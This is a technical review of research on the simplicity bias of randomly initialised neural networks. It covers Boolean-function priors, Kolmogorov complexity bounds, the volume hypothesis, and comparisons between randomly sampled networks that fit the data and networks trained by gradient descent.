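| $x_1$ and not $x_2$ | 1 | 1/8 |
| $x_2$ and not $x_1$ | 1 | 1/8 |
| $x_1$ | 2 | 1/8 |
| $x_2$ | 2 | 1/8 |
| $x_1$ or $x_2$ | 3 | 1/4 |

With two input variables, the number of input points classified as 1 is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) prove in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* that, for any number $d$ of input variables, every count from 0 to $2^d-1$ has probability $2^{-d}$. The result requires only that the weights have a continuous distribution that stays the same when any weight changes sign.

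To see why, fix the sizes of the weights and draw only their signs. Let $N$ be the set of inputs with negative weights, and let $x'$ be the input $x$ with the entries in $N$ flipped between 0 and 1. Then

$$\sum_i w_ix_i=\sum_i|w_i|\,x'_i-\sum_{i\in N}|w_i|.$$

The neuron therefore outputs 1 exactly when the weights selected by $x'$ have a larger total size than those in $N$. As $x$ runs through all inputs, $x'$ selects every subset of the weights once, so the number of inputs classified as 1 is the number of subsets with a larger total than $N$. With probability one, no two subsets have the same total, so the $2^d$ equally likely choices of $N$ give each count from 0 to $2^d - 1$ exactly once.

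With seven input bits, the function that is always 0 has probability 1/128. Seven functions classify exactly one input as 1, and their average probability is 1/896. The functions that classify half the inputs as 1 also have a total probability of 1/128, but there are many more of them, so each is much less likely on average. The prior thus favours individual functions that give nearly all inputs the same label. Balance between the labels is only a crude measure of simplicity, though, since the function that copies the first input bit is perfectly balanced but very simple.

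### Boolean functions of seven inputs

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) studies a ReLU network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons each and one binary output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so we can write each function as a list of 128 output bits. There are $2^{128}$ such functions (about $3.4\times10^{38}$), and the network can compute almost all of them.

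They drew up to ten billion sets of weights and counted the resulting functions. If all functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing even one function twice would be about $10^{-19}$. In fact many functions recurred, and their frequencies closely followed Zipf's law. The function of rank $r$, with the most common ranked first, had a probability of about

$$\frac{1}{r\ln 2^{128}}\approx\frac{1}{89\,r}.$$

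The most common function therefore appears about once in 89 draws. Drawing the weights from a uniform distribution instead of a normal one, or changing the variance of the normal distribution, made little difference to this curve.

Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. They get this figure by extending Zipf's law to all $2^{128}$ functions, since ten billion draws can measure only about ten orders of magnitude directly.

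### Probability and complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity $K(f)$ of a function is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints its table of outputs. No algorithm can compute it for every function, so researchers use substitutes. For the Boolean network, Valle Pérez and colleagues mainly used Lempel–Ziv complexity, a measure from file compression. It counts the different patterns needed to rebuild the function's 128 output bits, so repetitive outputs have low complexity.

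All the functions that appeared often had low Lempel–Ziv complexity, and the highest probability at each level of complexity fell roughly exponentially:

$$P(f)\lesssim 2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b},$$

where $\tilde K$ is the substitute measure, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the network but not on the function.

A result from algorithmic information theory predicts this form. Just as Morse code uses short signals for common letters, an efficient code can give each function a codeword of about $\log_2(1/P(f))$ bits. Anyone who knows the network and the distribution of its weights can reconstruct the code. A description of $f$ can therefore consist of a short program that specifies the network and this distribution, followed by the codeword. If the program takes $c$ bits, then $K(f)\le\log_2(1/P(f))+c$. A function with a high probability must therefore have a short description, and rearranging the inequality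 gives $P(f)\le 2^{c-K(f)}$.

The converse need not hold, since a function with a short description can still be very rare. The argument also does not show that the prior is biased, because a prior that gave all $2^{128}$ functions the same probability would satisfy the inequality too. Evidence for the bias has to come from measurements or from direct proofs like the one for a single neuron. The argument applies to true Kolmogorov complexity, and it is not fully understood why it works so well with computable substitutes.

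A function's probability also fell as the shortest Boolean expression found for it grew longer, and as its output became more sensitive to changes in one or two inputs. Valle Pérez and colleagues then labelled 1,000 CIFAR10 images with 250 random draws of a four-layer convolutional network. The more probable labellings had fewer images whose label would change if the image were altered slightly.

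### How strong the bias has to be

There are at most $2^K$ descriptions of $K$ bits, and the number of functions with complexity $K$ grows at about this rate, so a bias towards simplicity has to offset this growth. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, argue that ordinary networks have almost exactly the bias required. If $P(f)$ is proportional to $2^{-K}$, the two exponentials cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function at any level of complexity.

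If the bias is slightly weaker, with $P(f)$ proportional to $2^{-\alpha K}$ and $\alpha$ slightly below 1, the total probability of all functions with complexity $K$ is proportional to $2^{(1-\alpha)K}$, which grows exponentially with $K$.

| $\alpha$ | Probability of complexity 120 compared with complexity 20 |
|---|---|
| 1 | Equal |
| 0.9 | About 1,000 times higher |
| 0.5 | About $10^{15}$ times higher |

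To test whether this bias matters for learning, Mingard and colleagues needed to change it while keeping the architecture fixed. The prior of a ReLU network hardly depends on the size of its weights, so they used tanh, an S-shaped activation function that levels off at −1 and 1. In a deep tanh network with small weights, similar inputs become more alike from layer to layer. With larger weights, they move apart until nearly identical inputs have almost unrelated outputs. Theorists call this the chaotic regime.

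The experiment used ten-layer networks on the seven-input Boolean problem. The parameter $\sigma_w$ sets the size of the initial weights. At $\sigma_w=1$, the random networks were spread almost evenly over levels of complexity. At $\sigma_w=8$, in the chaotic regime, the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times more probable than the average function, but almost every random network produced a complex function because complex functions are so numerous.

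Mingard and colleagues then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About $2\times10^{19}$ functions fit any such training set. For simple targets, the networks that started at $\sigma_w=1$ had much lower test errors than the chaotic networks. They typically learned functions simpler than the target, while the chaotic networks usually learned functions more complex than the target. Both kinds did badly on very complex targets.

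In another test, they discarded every learned function above a chosen complexity. As they raised this limit above the target's complexity, test error rose steadily for an unbiased learner, which picks uniformly among the functions that fit the training data, but hardly changed for networks with $\sigma_w=1$. Being able to represent complex functions did these networks little harm because they seldom learned such functions.

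Fully connected tanh networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR10 showed the same trend, with larger initial weights or more layers moving them further into the chaotic regime and raising their test error. But changing the initial weights also changes where training starts and how it proceeds, so the prior may not be the only cause. The strongest evidence for the prior comes from the Boolean problem. Mingard and colleagues multiplied the prior probability of each level of complexity by an estimate of how well functions at that level could fit the data. The product closely predicted the complexity of the functions that trained networks found, at both values of $\sigma_w$.

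### Which components make random networks simple

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) looked for the source of the bias by changing one component at a time. They evaluated random networks with two inputs on a grid of 64 by 64 points, so that each function became a greyscale image. They measured complexity by how rapidly the image varied, the degree of the polynomials needed to approximate it, and how well it compressed. The three measures agreed closely.

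| Lower complexity | No effect | Higher complexity |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and similar activations | Width | Other activations, such as tanh, Gaussian and sine |
| Small weights | Size of the neurons' offsets | Large weights |
| Layer normalisation | | Depth |
| Residual connections | | Multiplying one internal signal by another |

Depth and large weights greatly increase the complexity of tanh, Gaussian and sine networks but have almost no effect on plain ReLU networks. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside each layer to a standard size, removes the effect of weight size for every activation. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, keep complexity low at any depth because the signal can bypass the non-linear steps.

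Teney and colleagues also built a network whose hidden neurons compute waves with fixed frequencies, covering low and high frequencies equally. Training adjusts only the positions of the waves and their output weights. With random weights, the network produces functions that look like white noise. After training, it fit part of a photograph perfectly, but its predictions for the missing pixels looked random. A network trained by gradient descent can therefore fit its data without generalising.

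The same components matter in transformers, the architecture behind language models such as GPT-2. Untrained versions of GPT-2 generated fairly repetitive sequences of 100 tokens. Replacing the standard activation with tanh or sine made the sequences more complex, while using ReLU made them simpler.

Teney and colleagues conclude that neural networks have no inherent simplicity bias. This is compatible with probability falling exponentially with complexity, as the chaotic tanh networks show. Each simple function can be far more probable than each complex one, even when complex functions together take up nearly all of the probability, because there are so many more of them.

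### The infinite-width limit

Neal's Gaussian-process limit follows from the central limit theorem. Before the final threshold, the output of a random two-layer network is a sum of $m$ independent terms $a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x)$, scaled by $1/\sqrt m$, so its outputs at any fixed set of inputs become jointly normal as $m$ grows. Their covariance is the random-feature kernel. The same argument applies layer by layer to deeper networks, and convolutional and residual networks have similar limits.

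In this limit, a classifier gives two inputs the same label with probability $\tfrac12+\arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between their outputs. The table gives the values for two perpendicular inputs of equal length in very wide ReLU networks without offsets.

| Hidden layers | Correlation of outputs | Probability of the same label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
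| 2 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

If labels were drawn by coin toss, two inputs would share a label with probability 0.5. In a random network, each extra layer makes the labels of different inputs more alike, which favours functions that are nearly constant. Mingard and colleagues (2019) prove that, in the limit of infinite width, adding ReLU layers strengthens the bias towards unbalanced functions, which give most inputs the same label, whatever the distribution of inputs.

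The limit also connects the two uses of random networks. If we write a random function as $f=\sum_i c_i\psi_i$, where $\psi_i$ are the eigenfunctions of the kernel and $\mu_i$ their eigenvalues, the coefficients are independent normal variables with variances $\mu_i$. The probability density of any finite set of them is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\tfrac12\sum_i \frac{c_i^2}{\mu_i}\Big).$$

For a very wide random-feature model, the minimum-norm solution is the exact fit for which this sum is smallest. A random-feature model therefore needs the fewest examples to learn the patterns that make up most of a random network's output.

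The limiting prior does not depend on width, which also helps explain why Teney and colleagues found that width has no effect on complexity. Valle Pérez and colleagues checked the Gaussian process approximation on ten MNIST images, using a network with two hidden layers of 784 neurons. In ten million draws, the frequencies of the labellings agreed closely with those of the Gaussian process.

Width has a different effect if "simple" means that a small network could compute the function. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) describes a 2024 proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that functions occupy a disproportionately large part of a wide network's weight space if much narrower networks can also compute them.

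### From simple functions to good predictions

A high prior probability can guarantee good predictions for a learner that chooses among the functions that fit the data in proportion to their prior probability. Let $P(S)$ be the probability that a random network gives all $n$ training examples their correct labels. According to a theorem from the PAC-Bayes family, which bounds test error using a prior, the learner's expected test error $\varepsilon$ satisfies

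$$-\ln(1-\varepsilon)\le\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(S)}+\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}}{n-1}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training set. If every labelling had the same probability, $P(S)$ would be $2^{-n}$, and the bound would be about 50%, no better than guessing.

Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated $P(S)$ from the Gaussian process for tasks with 10,000 training images, with the image classes split into two groups. They compared the bound with the test error of networks trained by stochastic gradient descent.

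| Task and network | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 2.3% | 13.4% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 3.1% | 16.9% |
| CIFAR10, convolutional | 32.0% | 48.5% |
| CIFAR10, fully connected | 34.1% | 51.8% |

The bounds rank the tasks correctly, but on CIFAR10 they are either barely better than guessing or worse than guessing. They also depend on the assumed variance of the weights. When Valle Pérez and colleagues used the much smaller variance measured in trained networks, the bounds rose above 50%.

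The bound of 13.4% corresponds to a $P(S)$ of about $10^{-619}$, which is far larger than the probability of getting all 10,000 labels right by tossing coins, about $10^{-3010}$. The average number of random networks that must be drawn to fit the data is $1/P(S)$. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) points out that a few draws may be enough if the target is simple, but fitting all these MNIST labels would take about $10^{619}$ draws, which is infeasible.

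Such a prior is useful only if the target is simple. For every Boolean target, there is another that agrees with it on the training inputs and disagrees on all the others. Any learner that gets a share $p$ of the unseen inputs right for one target gets the same share wrong for the other, so every learner is right on half the unseen inputs when averaged over all targets. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that their seven-input network did no better than guessing on truly random functions, and sometimes worse.

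The target function must also be simple in the sense that the network favours. The parity function, which is 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1, has a very short program. But changing any one input changes its output, and writing parity on seven inputs as an "or" of "and" terms takes 64 terms, so parity is as complex as possible by both of these measures. A function's Lempel–Ziv complexity can also change with the order in which we list the inputs.

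Teney and colleagues tested networks on a related task, which was to add several integers from 0 to 15, divide the sum by $M$, and decide whether the remainder is at most $M/2$. The rule is equally short for every $M$, but its output changes more often when $M$ is small. ReLU networks generalised for $M=10$, but for $M=7$ and $M=4$ they could fit the training data perfectly and still failed on new examples. Some networks with other activations solved all three versions after the researchers tuned the scale of the signals entering the activation. Others failed at every scale, so matching the target's overall complexity was not enough.

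A preference for simple functions can also lead a network to learn the wrong rule. In another test, the researchers gave each MNIST digit a grey band whose brightness nearly always matched the label. Networks biased towards low complexity relied on the band, while those with an intermediate bias were better at recognising the digit itself. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites a study that constructed noisy data sets that transformers fail to learn because of the models' extreme simplicity bias.

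ReLU networks are nevertheless well suited to images. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to search for the best activation function for each task. For image classification, it found activations nearly identical to the ReLU and its smooth variant, the GELU. For several other tasks, activations that favour more complex functions did better.

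A prior does not determine which functions gradient descent will find. When Teney and colleagues trained ReLU networks to reproduce a photograph, the networks' functions became much more complex than those of random ReLU networks. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer returned the complexity to its initial low level, so training had arranged the weights in a way that random draws almost never produce.

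## Do randomly sampled networks that fit the data predict as well as trained ones?

On small training sets, randomly sampled networks that fit the data predict much better than random guessing, but clearly worse than well-trained networks of the same architecture. The gap in accuracy narrows as the training set grows, at least up to a few hundred examples. Researchers disagree about how much of the success of ordinary training is due to gradient descent.

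Guess-and-check redraws all the weights of a network until the network fits every training example. Averaging the test error over many such fits estimates

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\text{test error}(\theta)\mid\text{training error}(\theta)=0],$$

where the average is over random weights $\theta$. The volume hypothesis is the claim that this average is low because, among the weight settings that fit the data, those that generalise well take up most of the volume. If it is true, almost any method of finding a fit should generalise, and the special properties of gradient descent matter little.

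Suppose the two-input neuron from the previous section has to fit one training example, the input $(1,1)$ with label 1. Three of its six functions do so: $x_1$ and $x_2$, with prior probability 1/8 each, and "$x_1$ or $x_2$", with probability 1/4. Half of all draws therefore fit the example, and half of those compute "$x_1$ or $x_2$". If that is the true rule, a sampled neuron that fits the example labels the unseen input $(1,0)$ correctly with probability 3/4.

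In general, guess-and-check returns a function $f$ that fits the training set $S$ with probability

$$P_B(f\mid S)=\frac{P(f)}{P(S)},$$

where $P(f)$ is the prior probability of $f$ and $P(S)$ is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. Bayesian statisticians call this the posterior. The data remove the functions that do not fit, and the prior decides among the rest.

### Does gradient descent choose functions by their volume?

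*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) tested the claim that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) reaches each individual function about as often as guess-and-check would. This claim is stronger than the volume hypothesis.

They defined a function by the labels it gives to a set of test inputs. With 100 test images and two classes, for example, there are $2^{100}$ possible functions. In each experiment they trained between 10,000 and a million networks from different random starting weights, and stopped training each one after the first pass through the data at which it classified every training example correctly. They then estimated $P_{\text{SGD}}(f\mid S)$ by counting how often each labelling of the test set appeared.

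Guess-and-check was far too slow for these tasks, so they estimated $P_B(f\mid S)$ from the Gaussian process that describes infinitely wide random networks. For networks trained on the squared error, they conditioned the process on training targets of −1 and 1, then sampled outputs from it. For networks trained on the usual classification loss, they approximated the probability that all the outputs had the right signs.

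The two probabilities agreed closely for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, on images, film reviews and ionosphere data, and for several variants of SGD. Among the functions that fit the training set, $P_B$ varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude. SGD mostly found functions from the tiny fraction with the highest probabilities, which had low test error. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the architecture is the main source of the inductive bias and that the optimiser only has second-order effects. Changing the batch size, for instance, changed how often a variant of SGD found each function, but a suitable change in the learning rate offset this effect.

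Sampling and SGD can agree closely on a scale of hundreds of orders of magnitude and still differ enough to matter in practice. If SGD reached the best function ten times as often as sampling does, they would differ by only one order of magnitude there, but SGD's average test error could be much lower. The comparison also relies on an infinite-width approximation, so it does not directly show what sampling a network of ordinary size would produce.

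### Guessing the weights of an image classifier

*Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) reported results from guess-and-check itself, using LeNet, a small convolutional network with over 10,000 weights, to separate two classes of MNIST or CIFAR10 images. Each weight was drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The training sets had only 2 to 32 images because the number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the number of images. If random networks fit the labels no more often than coin tosses do, it takes about 65,000 networks on average to find one that fits 16 images, and about 4.3 billion for 32.

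The network was large enough that it could have fit the training set while misclassifying all 10,000 test images. Yet the sampled networks had test accuracies similar to those of networks trained by SGD, and much higher than those of linear models. For larger training sets, Chiang and colleagues used methods that search for better weights without calculating gradients, and these generalised about as well as SGD. They acknowledged that this does not test the volume hypothesis directly, because a search does not sample evenly from the networks that fit the data.

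Chiang and colleagues scaled each layer's weights to a standard size, sorted the networks by training loss, and compared sampled networks with SGD-trained ones only when their losses were similar. Without this sorting, they said, SGD would look much better, because most of the sampled networks had high losses.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a problem with how the SGD networks had been trained. They repeated the experiment with 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. For each method and each distribution of the weights, they collected 2,000 LeNets that fit the images.

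| Method | Distribution of the random weights | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guess-and-check | Uniform between −1 and 1 | 82.8% |
| SGD | Uniform between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD | Standard initialisation | 96.3% |

Kaiming initialisation, the standard method, scales each layer's weights to its number of inputs. With weights between −1 and 1, the network's outputs are very large. The classification loss on an example is $\log(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the difference between the outputs for the right and the wrong class. Its gradient with respect to $z$ has size $1/(1+e^z)$, which is about two billionths at $z=20$. Once such a network classifies the training images correctly, its gradients almost vanish and training effectively stops, often with a decision boundary very close to some of the images.

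Guess-and-check does not have this problem, because multiplying all the weights of a ReLU layer by a positive number does not change the classification. Better initial weights therefore improved SGD but did not affect guess-and-check. The trained networks misclassified 3.7% of the test images, and the sampled networks misclassified 17.2%.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess-and-check. These networks already classified every training image correctly, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case. In this experiment, the networks that generalise best take up only a small part of the volume of parameter space that fits the training data, yet SGD finds them. The volume hypothesis still explains some of the generalisation, since 82.8% accuracy is much better than the 50% expected by chance.

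### Why a typical fit is worse than a trained one

Part of the gap may arise because guess-and-check picks one fit at random, whereas training a wide network tends towards something like an average of the fits. Suppose a very wide random network's outputs at two inputs have correlation 0.5, both inputs belong to class 1, and we train on the first and test on the second. A random network that labels the first input correctly gives the second the same label with probability $\tfrac12+\arcsin(0.5)/\pi=2/3$, by the formula in the previous section, so it is wrong a third of the time. The minimum-norm fit of the corresponding random-feature model, fitted to label 1 at the first input, predicts 0.5 at the second. This is positive, so it always classifies the second input correctly.

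Both methods use the same kernel here, but the sampled network does worse because its output contains random variation that the training example does not remove. A majority vote over many sampled networks would also give the right label. More training examples similar to the test input would constrain the outputs there more tightly and reduce the difference between one sampled network and the average.

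Peleg and Hein's margin measurements are consistent with this account. They estimated the margin, an image's distance from the decision boundary, by dividing the difference between a network's two outputs by the steepest slope they could find. Well-trained networks had much larger margins than sampled ones. But SGD also changes the hidden weights of a LeNet, so random variation in the choice of fit may not be the whole explanation. When Peleg and Hein stopped training after one pass, the distribution of margins resembled that of the sampled networks, but the SGD-trained networks were still more accurate at a given margin.

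### Do wider and deeper networks help?

If over-parametrisation improves generalisation through the architecture, guess-and-check should generalise better as the network grows. Chiang and colleagues reported that it does, as width increases. According to Peleg and Hein, this result depends on how the loss is normalised, because scaling the weights to a standard size does not make networks of different widths comparable. When they compared networks with similar margins instead, sampled networks generalised worse with width.

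They avoided the problem by averaging test accuracy over all the networks that fit the training set. For sampled networks, this average hardly changed with width, and neither did the probability that a random network fits the training set. For networks trained with SGD, the average clearly improved with width. The pattern held for LeNet, a fully connected network and a small residual network, on both MNIST and CIFAR10. It fits the theory of the infinite-width limit, in which the prior no longer depends on width. The benefit of width must then come from how SGD uses the extra neurons. The narrowest network could represent a good classifier, since SGD found one when given 400 examples, but SGD did not find one when given a few dozen.

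Adding layers, by contrast, made sampled networks predict worse in these experiments. Trained networks got worse or stayed the same, so Peleg and Hein attribute the decline to the architecture. They also found that deeper networks were less likely to fit the training set by chance, which they interpret as a sign that these networks compute more complex functions. But a stronger bias towards constant functions could also make a fit less likely, because a training set with two classes requires different labels. In the wide ReLU networks of the previous section, the probability that two perpendicular inputs get different labels falls from 0.40 with one hidden layer to 0.29 with three.

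Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that width and depth can also have the opposite effects. They studied matrix factorisation, in which the product of several weight matrices has to match some measurements of an unknown matrix. The model generalises if the product also matches the unmeasured part. Guess-and-check generalises worse as the weight matrices become wider and better as their number (the depth) grows.

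A two-by-two matrix shows why. Suppose we know that its first row is $(2,4)$, its second row begins with 3, and its rank is one. Its rows are then proportional, so the missing entry must be 6. A random model that multiplies a single column by a single row always produces a matrix of rank one, so any draw that gets the three known entries right also gets the fourth right.

Suppose the model now multiplies a $2\times m$ matrix by an $m\times2$ matrix, both with independent random entries of mean zero, and divides the result by $\sqrt m$. Each entry of the product is a sum of $m$ random terms. As $m$ grows, the four entries approach independent normal variables. Matching three of them then gives no information about the fourth, so guess-and-check fills in the missing entry with random noise. Gradient descent from small weights tends towards low-rank solutions, so it can still get close to 6.

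Depth has the opposite effect because multiplying many random matrices stretches one direction much more than the others. The product gets closer to rank one as the number of factors grows, which is the right bias if the unknown matrix has low rank. Ordinary wide ReLU networks don't have the problem with width, since their outputs at different inputs remain correlated in the infinite-width limit. Whether width or depth helps sampling therefore depends on how each changes the prior and on whether the target matches that prior.

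### What happens with more data?

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, by Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, extends the comparison to ten classes and as many as 600 training images. It also describes a conflict between the findings of Peleg and Hein and those of Yang and colleagues. Yang's group used simulation methods from molecular dynamics on larger training sets. They found in many models that typical low-loss networks generalised at least as well as networks trained with highly optimised SGD, although in one example this advantage disappeared in wide networks. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 images, so the size of the training set might explain the difference.

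To make counting possible, Pakman and colleagues restricted every weight to −1 or 1. Even their smallest network had 75,958 weights, which gives $2^{75{,}958}$ possible settings, so they estimated how many settings have each pair of training and test accuracies. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics. The algorithm flips a few weights at a time, and is more likely to accept a change that leads to a pair of accuracies that seems rare. It adjusts its estimates of rarity until it visits all pairs about equally often. The estimates then give the relative number of settings for each pair. The longest run took 645 hours.

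Nearly all the settings that fit every training image had close to the same test accuracy, so guess-and-check would almost always achieve about that accuracy. For the smallest network, the table compares this value with the average accuracy after training with either gradient descent on the whole training set or SGD on small batches.

| Data set | Training images | Random fit | Gradient descent | SGD |
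|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

Pakman and colleagues made twelve comparisons between randomly sampled and trained networks, using three networks, two data sets and two training methods. As the number of training images rose from 30 to 300, the gap in accuracy narrowed in all twelve. From 300 to 600 images, it narrowed further in eight and widened in four. With 600 images, the trained networks were still more accurate by 5 to 14 percentage points.

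A narrowing gap in accuracy need not mean that training matters less, because both accuracies are approaching 100%. For the smallest network on MNIST, random fits made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The data show that random fits improve greatly with more examples, but not that they will eventually match trained networks. Networks with two-valued weights may behave differently from ordinary networks, and training them requires a special version of gradient descent.

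These experiments add a further set of results on width and depth:

| Study | Setting | Effect of width on random fits | Effect of depth on random fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peleg and Hein | Two classes, up to 32 images | Almost none | Negative |
| Alexander and colleagues | Matrix factorisation | Negative | Positive |
| Pakman and colleagues | Ten classes, weights of −1 or 1 | Positive in five of six cases, by at most 2.4 points | Positive in three cases, negative in three |

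Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, suggest why more data should help. They measured the volume around individual trained networks by moving the weights in 500 random directions until the training loss on a small part of MNIST rose above a threshold. Networks trained on that part alone had large volumes and generalised badly. Networks trained on much more of MNIST also fit the small part and generalised far better, but had much smaller volumes. Networks that fit a small data set and generalise well therefore exist, but their small volumes make them hard to find.

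Adding correctly labelled examples shrank nearly all the volumes, but those of poorly generalising networks shrank faster, so the volumes of the better networks became relatively larger. Training with added wrongly labelled examples produced networks that fit the original data but generalised badly, and these had smaller volumes than normally trained networks. Fan and colleagues found exceptions in tasks based on a spiral and on modular arithmetic, where networks trained on less data sometimes had smaller volumes. Their method measures the region around one network at a time, so a type of solution with small regions could still dominate guess-and-check if it had very many of them.

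### How one small network accounts for many large ones

According to Pakman and colleagues, the volume hypothesis follows from simplicity bias and isn't a separate explanation. Whether a fit generalises depends on the true labels of unseen examples, so the volume of good fits depends on those labels as well as on the network and training set. Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) avoid this difficulty by assuming that a small network can compute the true function. They then prove that a randomly sampled larger network that fits the training data generalises, because the larger network can imitate the small one in very many ways.

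The proof compares two fractions of the weight space. Let $p$ be the fraction of all weight settings that compute the true function. Every one of them fits the data. A function with a test error above $\varepsilon$ gets $n$ independent training examples right with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n\le e^{-\varepsilon n}$. On average over training sets, settings that fit the data but have an error above $\varepsilon$ therefore make up at most a fraction $e^{-\varepsilon n}$ of the weight space. Among all the settings that fit, their expected share is at most

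$$\frac{e^{-\varepsilon n}}{p},\qquad\text{which is small once}\quad n\gg\frac{\ln(1/p)}{\varepsilon}.$$

The larger network makes $p$ surprisingly large. Suppose that the weights can take only the values −1, 0 and 1, that there are 10 inputs, and that a two-layer network with 5 hidden neurons computes the true function. A network with 1,000 hidden neurons can copy these 5 and give the other 995 output weights of zero. This fixes the 50 hidden weights of the copied neurons and all 1,000 output weights. The remaining 9,950 hidden weights can take any values, because their neurons don't affect the output. So at least a fraction $p=3^{-1{,}050}$ of all weight settings compute the true function.

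The number of examples needed for a test error of 10% is then about $1{,}050\times\ln3/0.1$, or 11,500. A bound based on all 11,000 weights would give about 121,000. Finding a fit by guessing could still take as many as $3^{1{,}050}$ draws on average, or about $10^{501}$.

The same idea works for deeper networks. If the small network has $w$ neurons per layer and the large one has $W$, we need to fix only the weights that lead into the $w$ copied neurons, which is about $wW$ weights per layer instead of $W^2$. With $D$ layers, the number of examples has to exceed about $wWD$, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on the desired accuracy. This grows with $W$ rather than $W^2$, so the theorem shows that extra width does less harm than the number of weights suggests, but it does not explain why wider networks often do better.

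The copying argument fails when weights can take any value in an interval, because the probability that a random weight is exactly zero is zero. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, solved this problem. They let every weight vary slightly around the value that copying or silencing requires, and count a prediction as correct if it is within a tolerance $\tau$ of the true value. The larger network then has a positive volume of near-copies, provided that the small network tolerates such changes. If the small network has $d$ layers, the probability of an incorrect prediction is, up to logarithmic factors, at most of order

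$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n}.$$

The extra factor $d$ arises because small changes in the weights can grow exponentially from layer to layer, so the near-copies must be more precise. The factor can be much smaller for small networks that are particularly stable.

Madhow and Wang also allow an adversary to change $m$ of the $n$ training labels by a limited amount. A random fit must reproduce the wrong labels, so no fit can equal the true function. Their proof constructs a network that combines the small network with extra neurons that produce a narrow spike at each corrupted example, and then counts the near-copies of this combination. Nothing in the argument requires the sampled network to contain such spikes. The bound becomes

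$$\frac{W\,(wD+m)\,d}{n}.$$

If a fixed fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong, a suitable choice of depth and number of examples gives a bound of about $W\varepsilon$, where $W$ is the number of neurons per layer. With 100 neurons per layer and 1% wrong labels, the bound is 1, which is trivial for a probability. The theorem thus shows that randomly sampled networks that fit the data can tolerate some wrong labels, but its bound is useful only when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/W$.

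### Would freezing the hidden layers change anything?

On LessWrong, a discussion forum, Chris Mingard and critics of this work debated whether trained features would help a network generalise at all if SGD chose functions by their volume. The debate began with a post by interstice, *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*. In the infinite-width limit, conditioning a random network on its training data doesn't change the distribution of its hidden neurons' functions, so a neuron that detects cars would have to be there by chance. But networks trained by SGD do learn such features, and can reuse them on new tasks with little data. Interstice therefore doubted that random sampling could describe SGD on complex tasks.

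Mingard replied that sampling makes features irrelevant to generalisation. He argued that drawing the hidden layers at random, freezing them and sampling only the output weights would give the same distribution over functions as sampling the whole network. He claimed this holds for networks of any width, because hidden layers that make an exact fit impossible are excluded from the calculation. If so, and if SGD behaves like a sampler, training the hidden layers cannot improve its inductive bias. Training them would still matter for expressivity, since a narrow network with random hidden layers may be unable to represent the target. His example was ImageNet, where each image consists of about 200,000 numbers and the layers of a typical network are at least a hundred times narrower.

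The equivalence holds in the infinite-width limit, but at finite width it depends on what freezing means. Let $h$ stand for the hidden weights and $P(S\mid h)$ for the probability that random output weights then fit the data. Sampling the whole network gives

$$P_B(f\mid S)=\sum_h P(h)\,\frac{P(S\mid h)}{P(S)}\,P(f\mid h,S),$$

with an integral in place of the sum if the weights are continuous. If we instead draw $h$ once and keep drawing output weights until one set fits, the factor $P(S\mid h)/P(S)$ is missing.

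Suppose there are two possible hidden layers, both equally likely. With one, a tenth of all random output weights fit the data, and with the other, a thousandth. Guess-and-check on the whole network would use the first hidden layer in 100 out of 101 successful draws. With frozen hidden layers, each would appear half the time. Removing hidden layers that cannot fit the data would not change these proportions, because both can fit it.

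So guess-and-check selects hidden layers that suit the training labels. This is a form of feature learning, and it can improve predictions if those hidden layers also suit the unseen data. Redrawing the hidden layer after every failed draw of the output weights would restore the equivalence, but that would be the same as sampling the whole network. In a very wide network, nearly all random hidden layers have almost the same kernel and therefore almost the same $P(S\mid h)$, so the selection has no effect.

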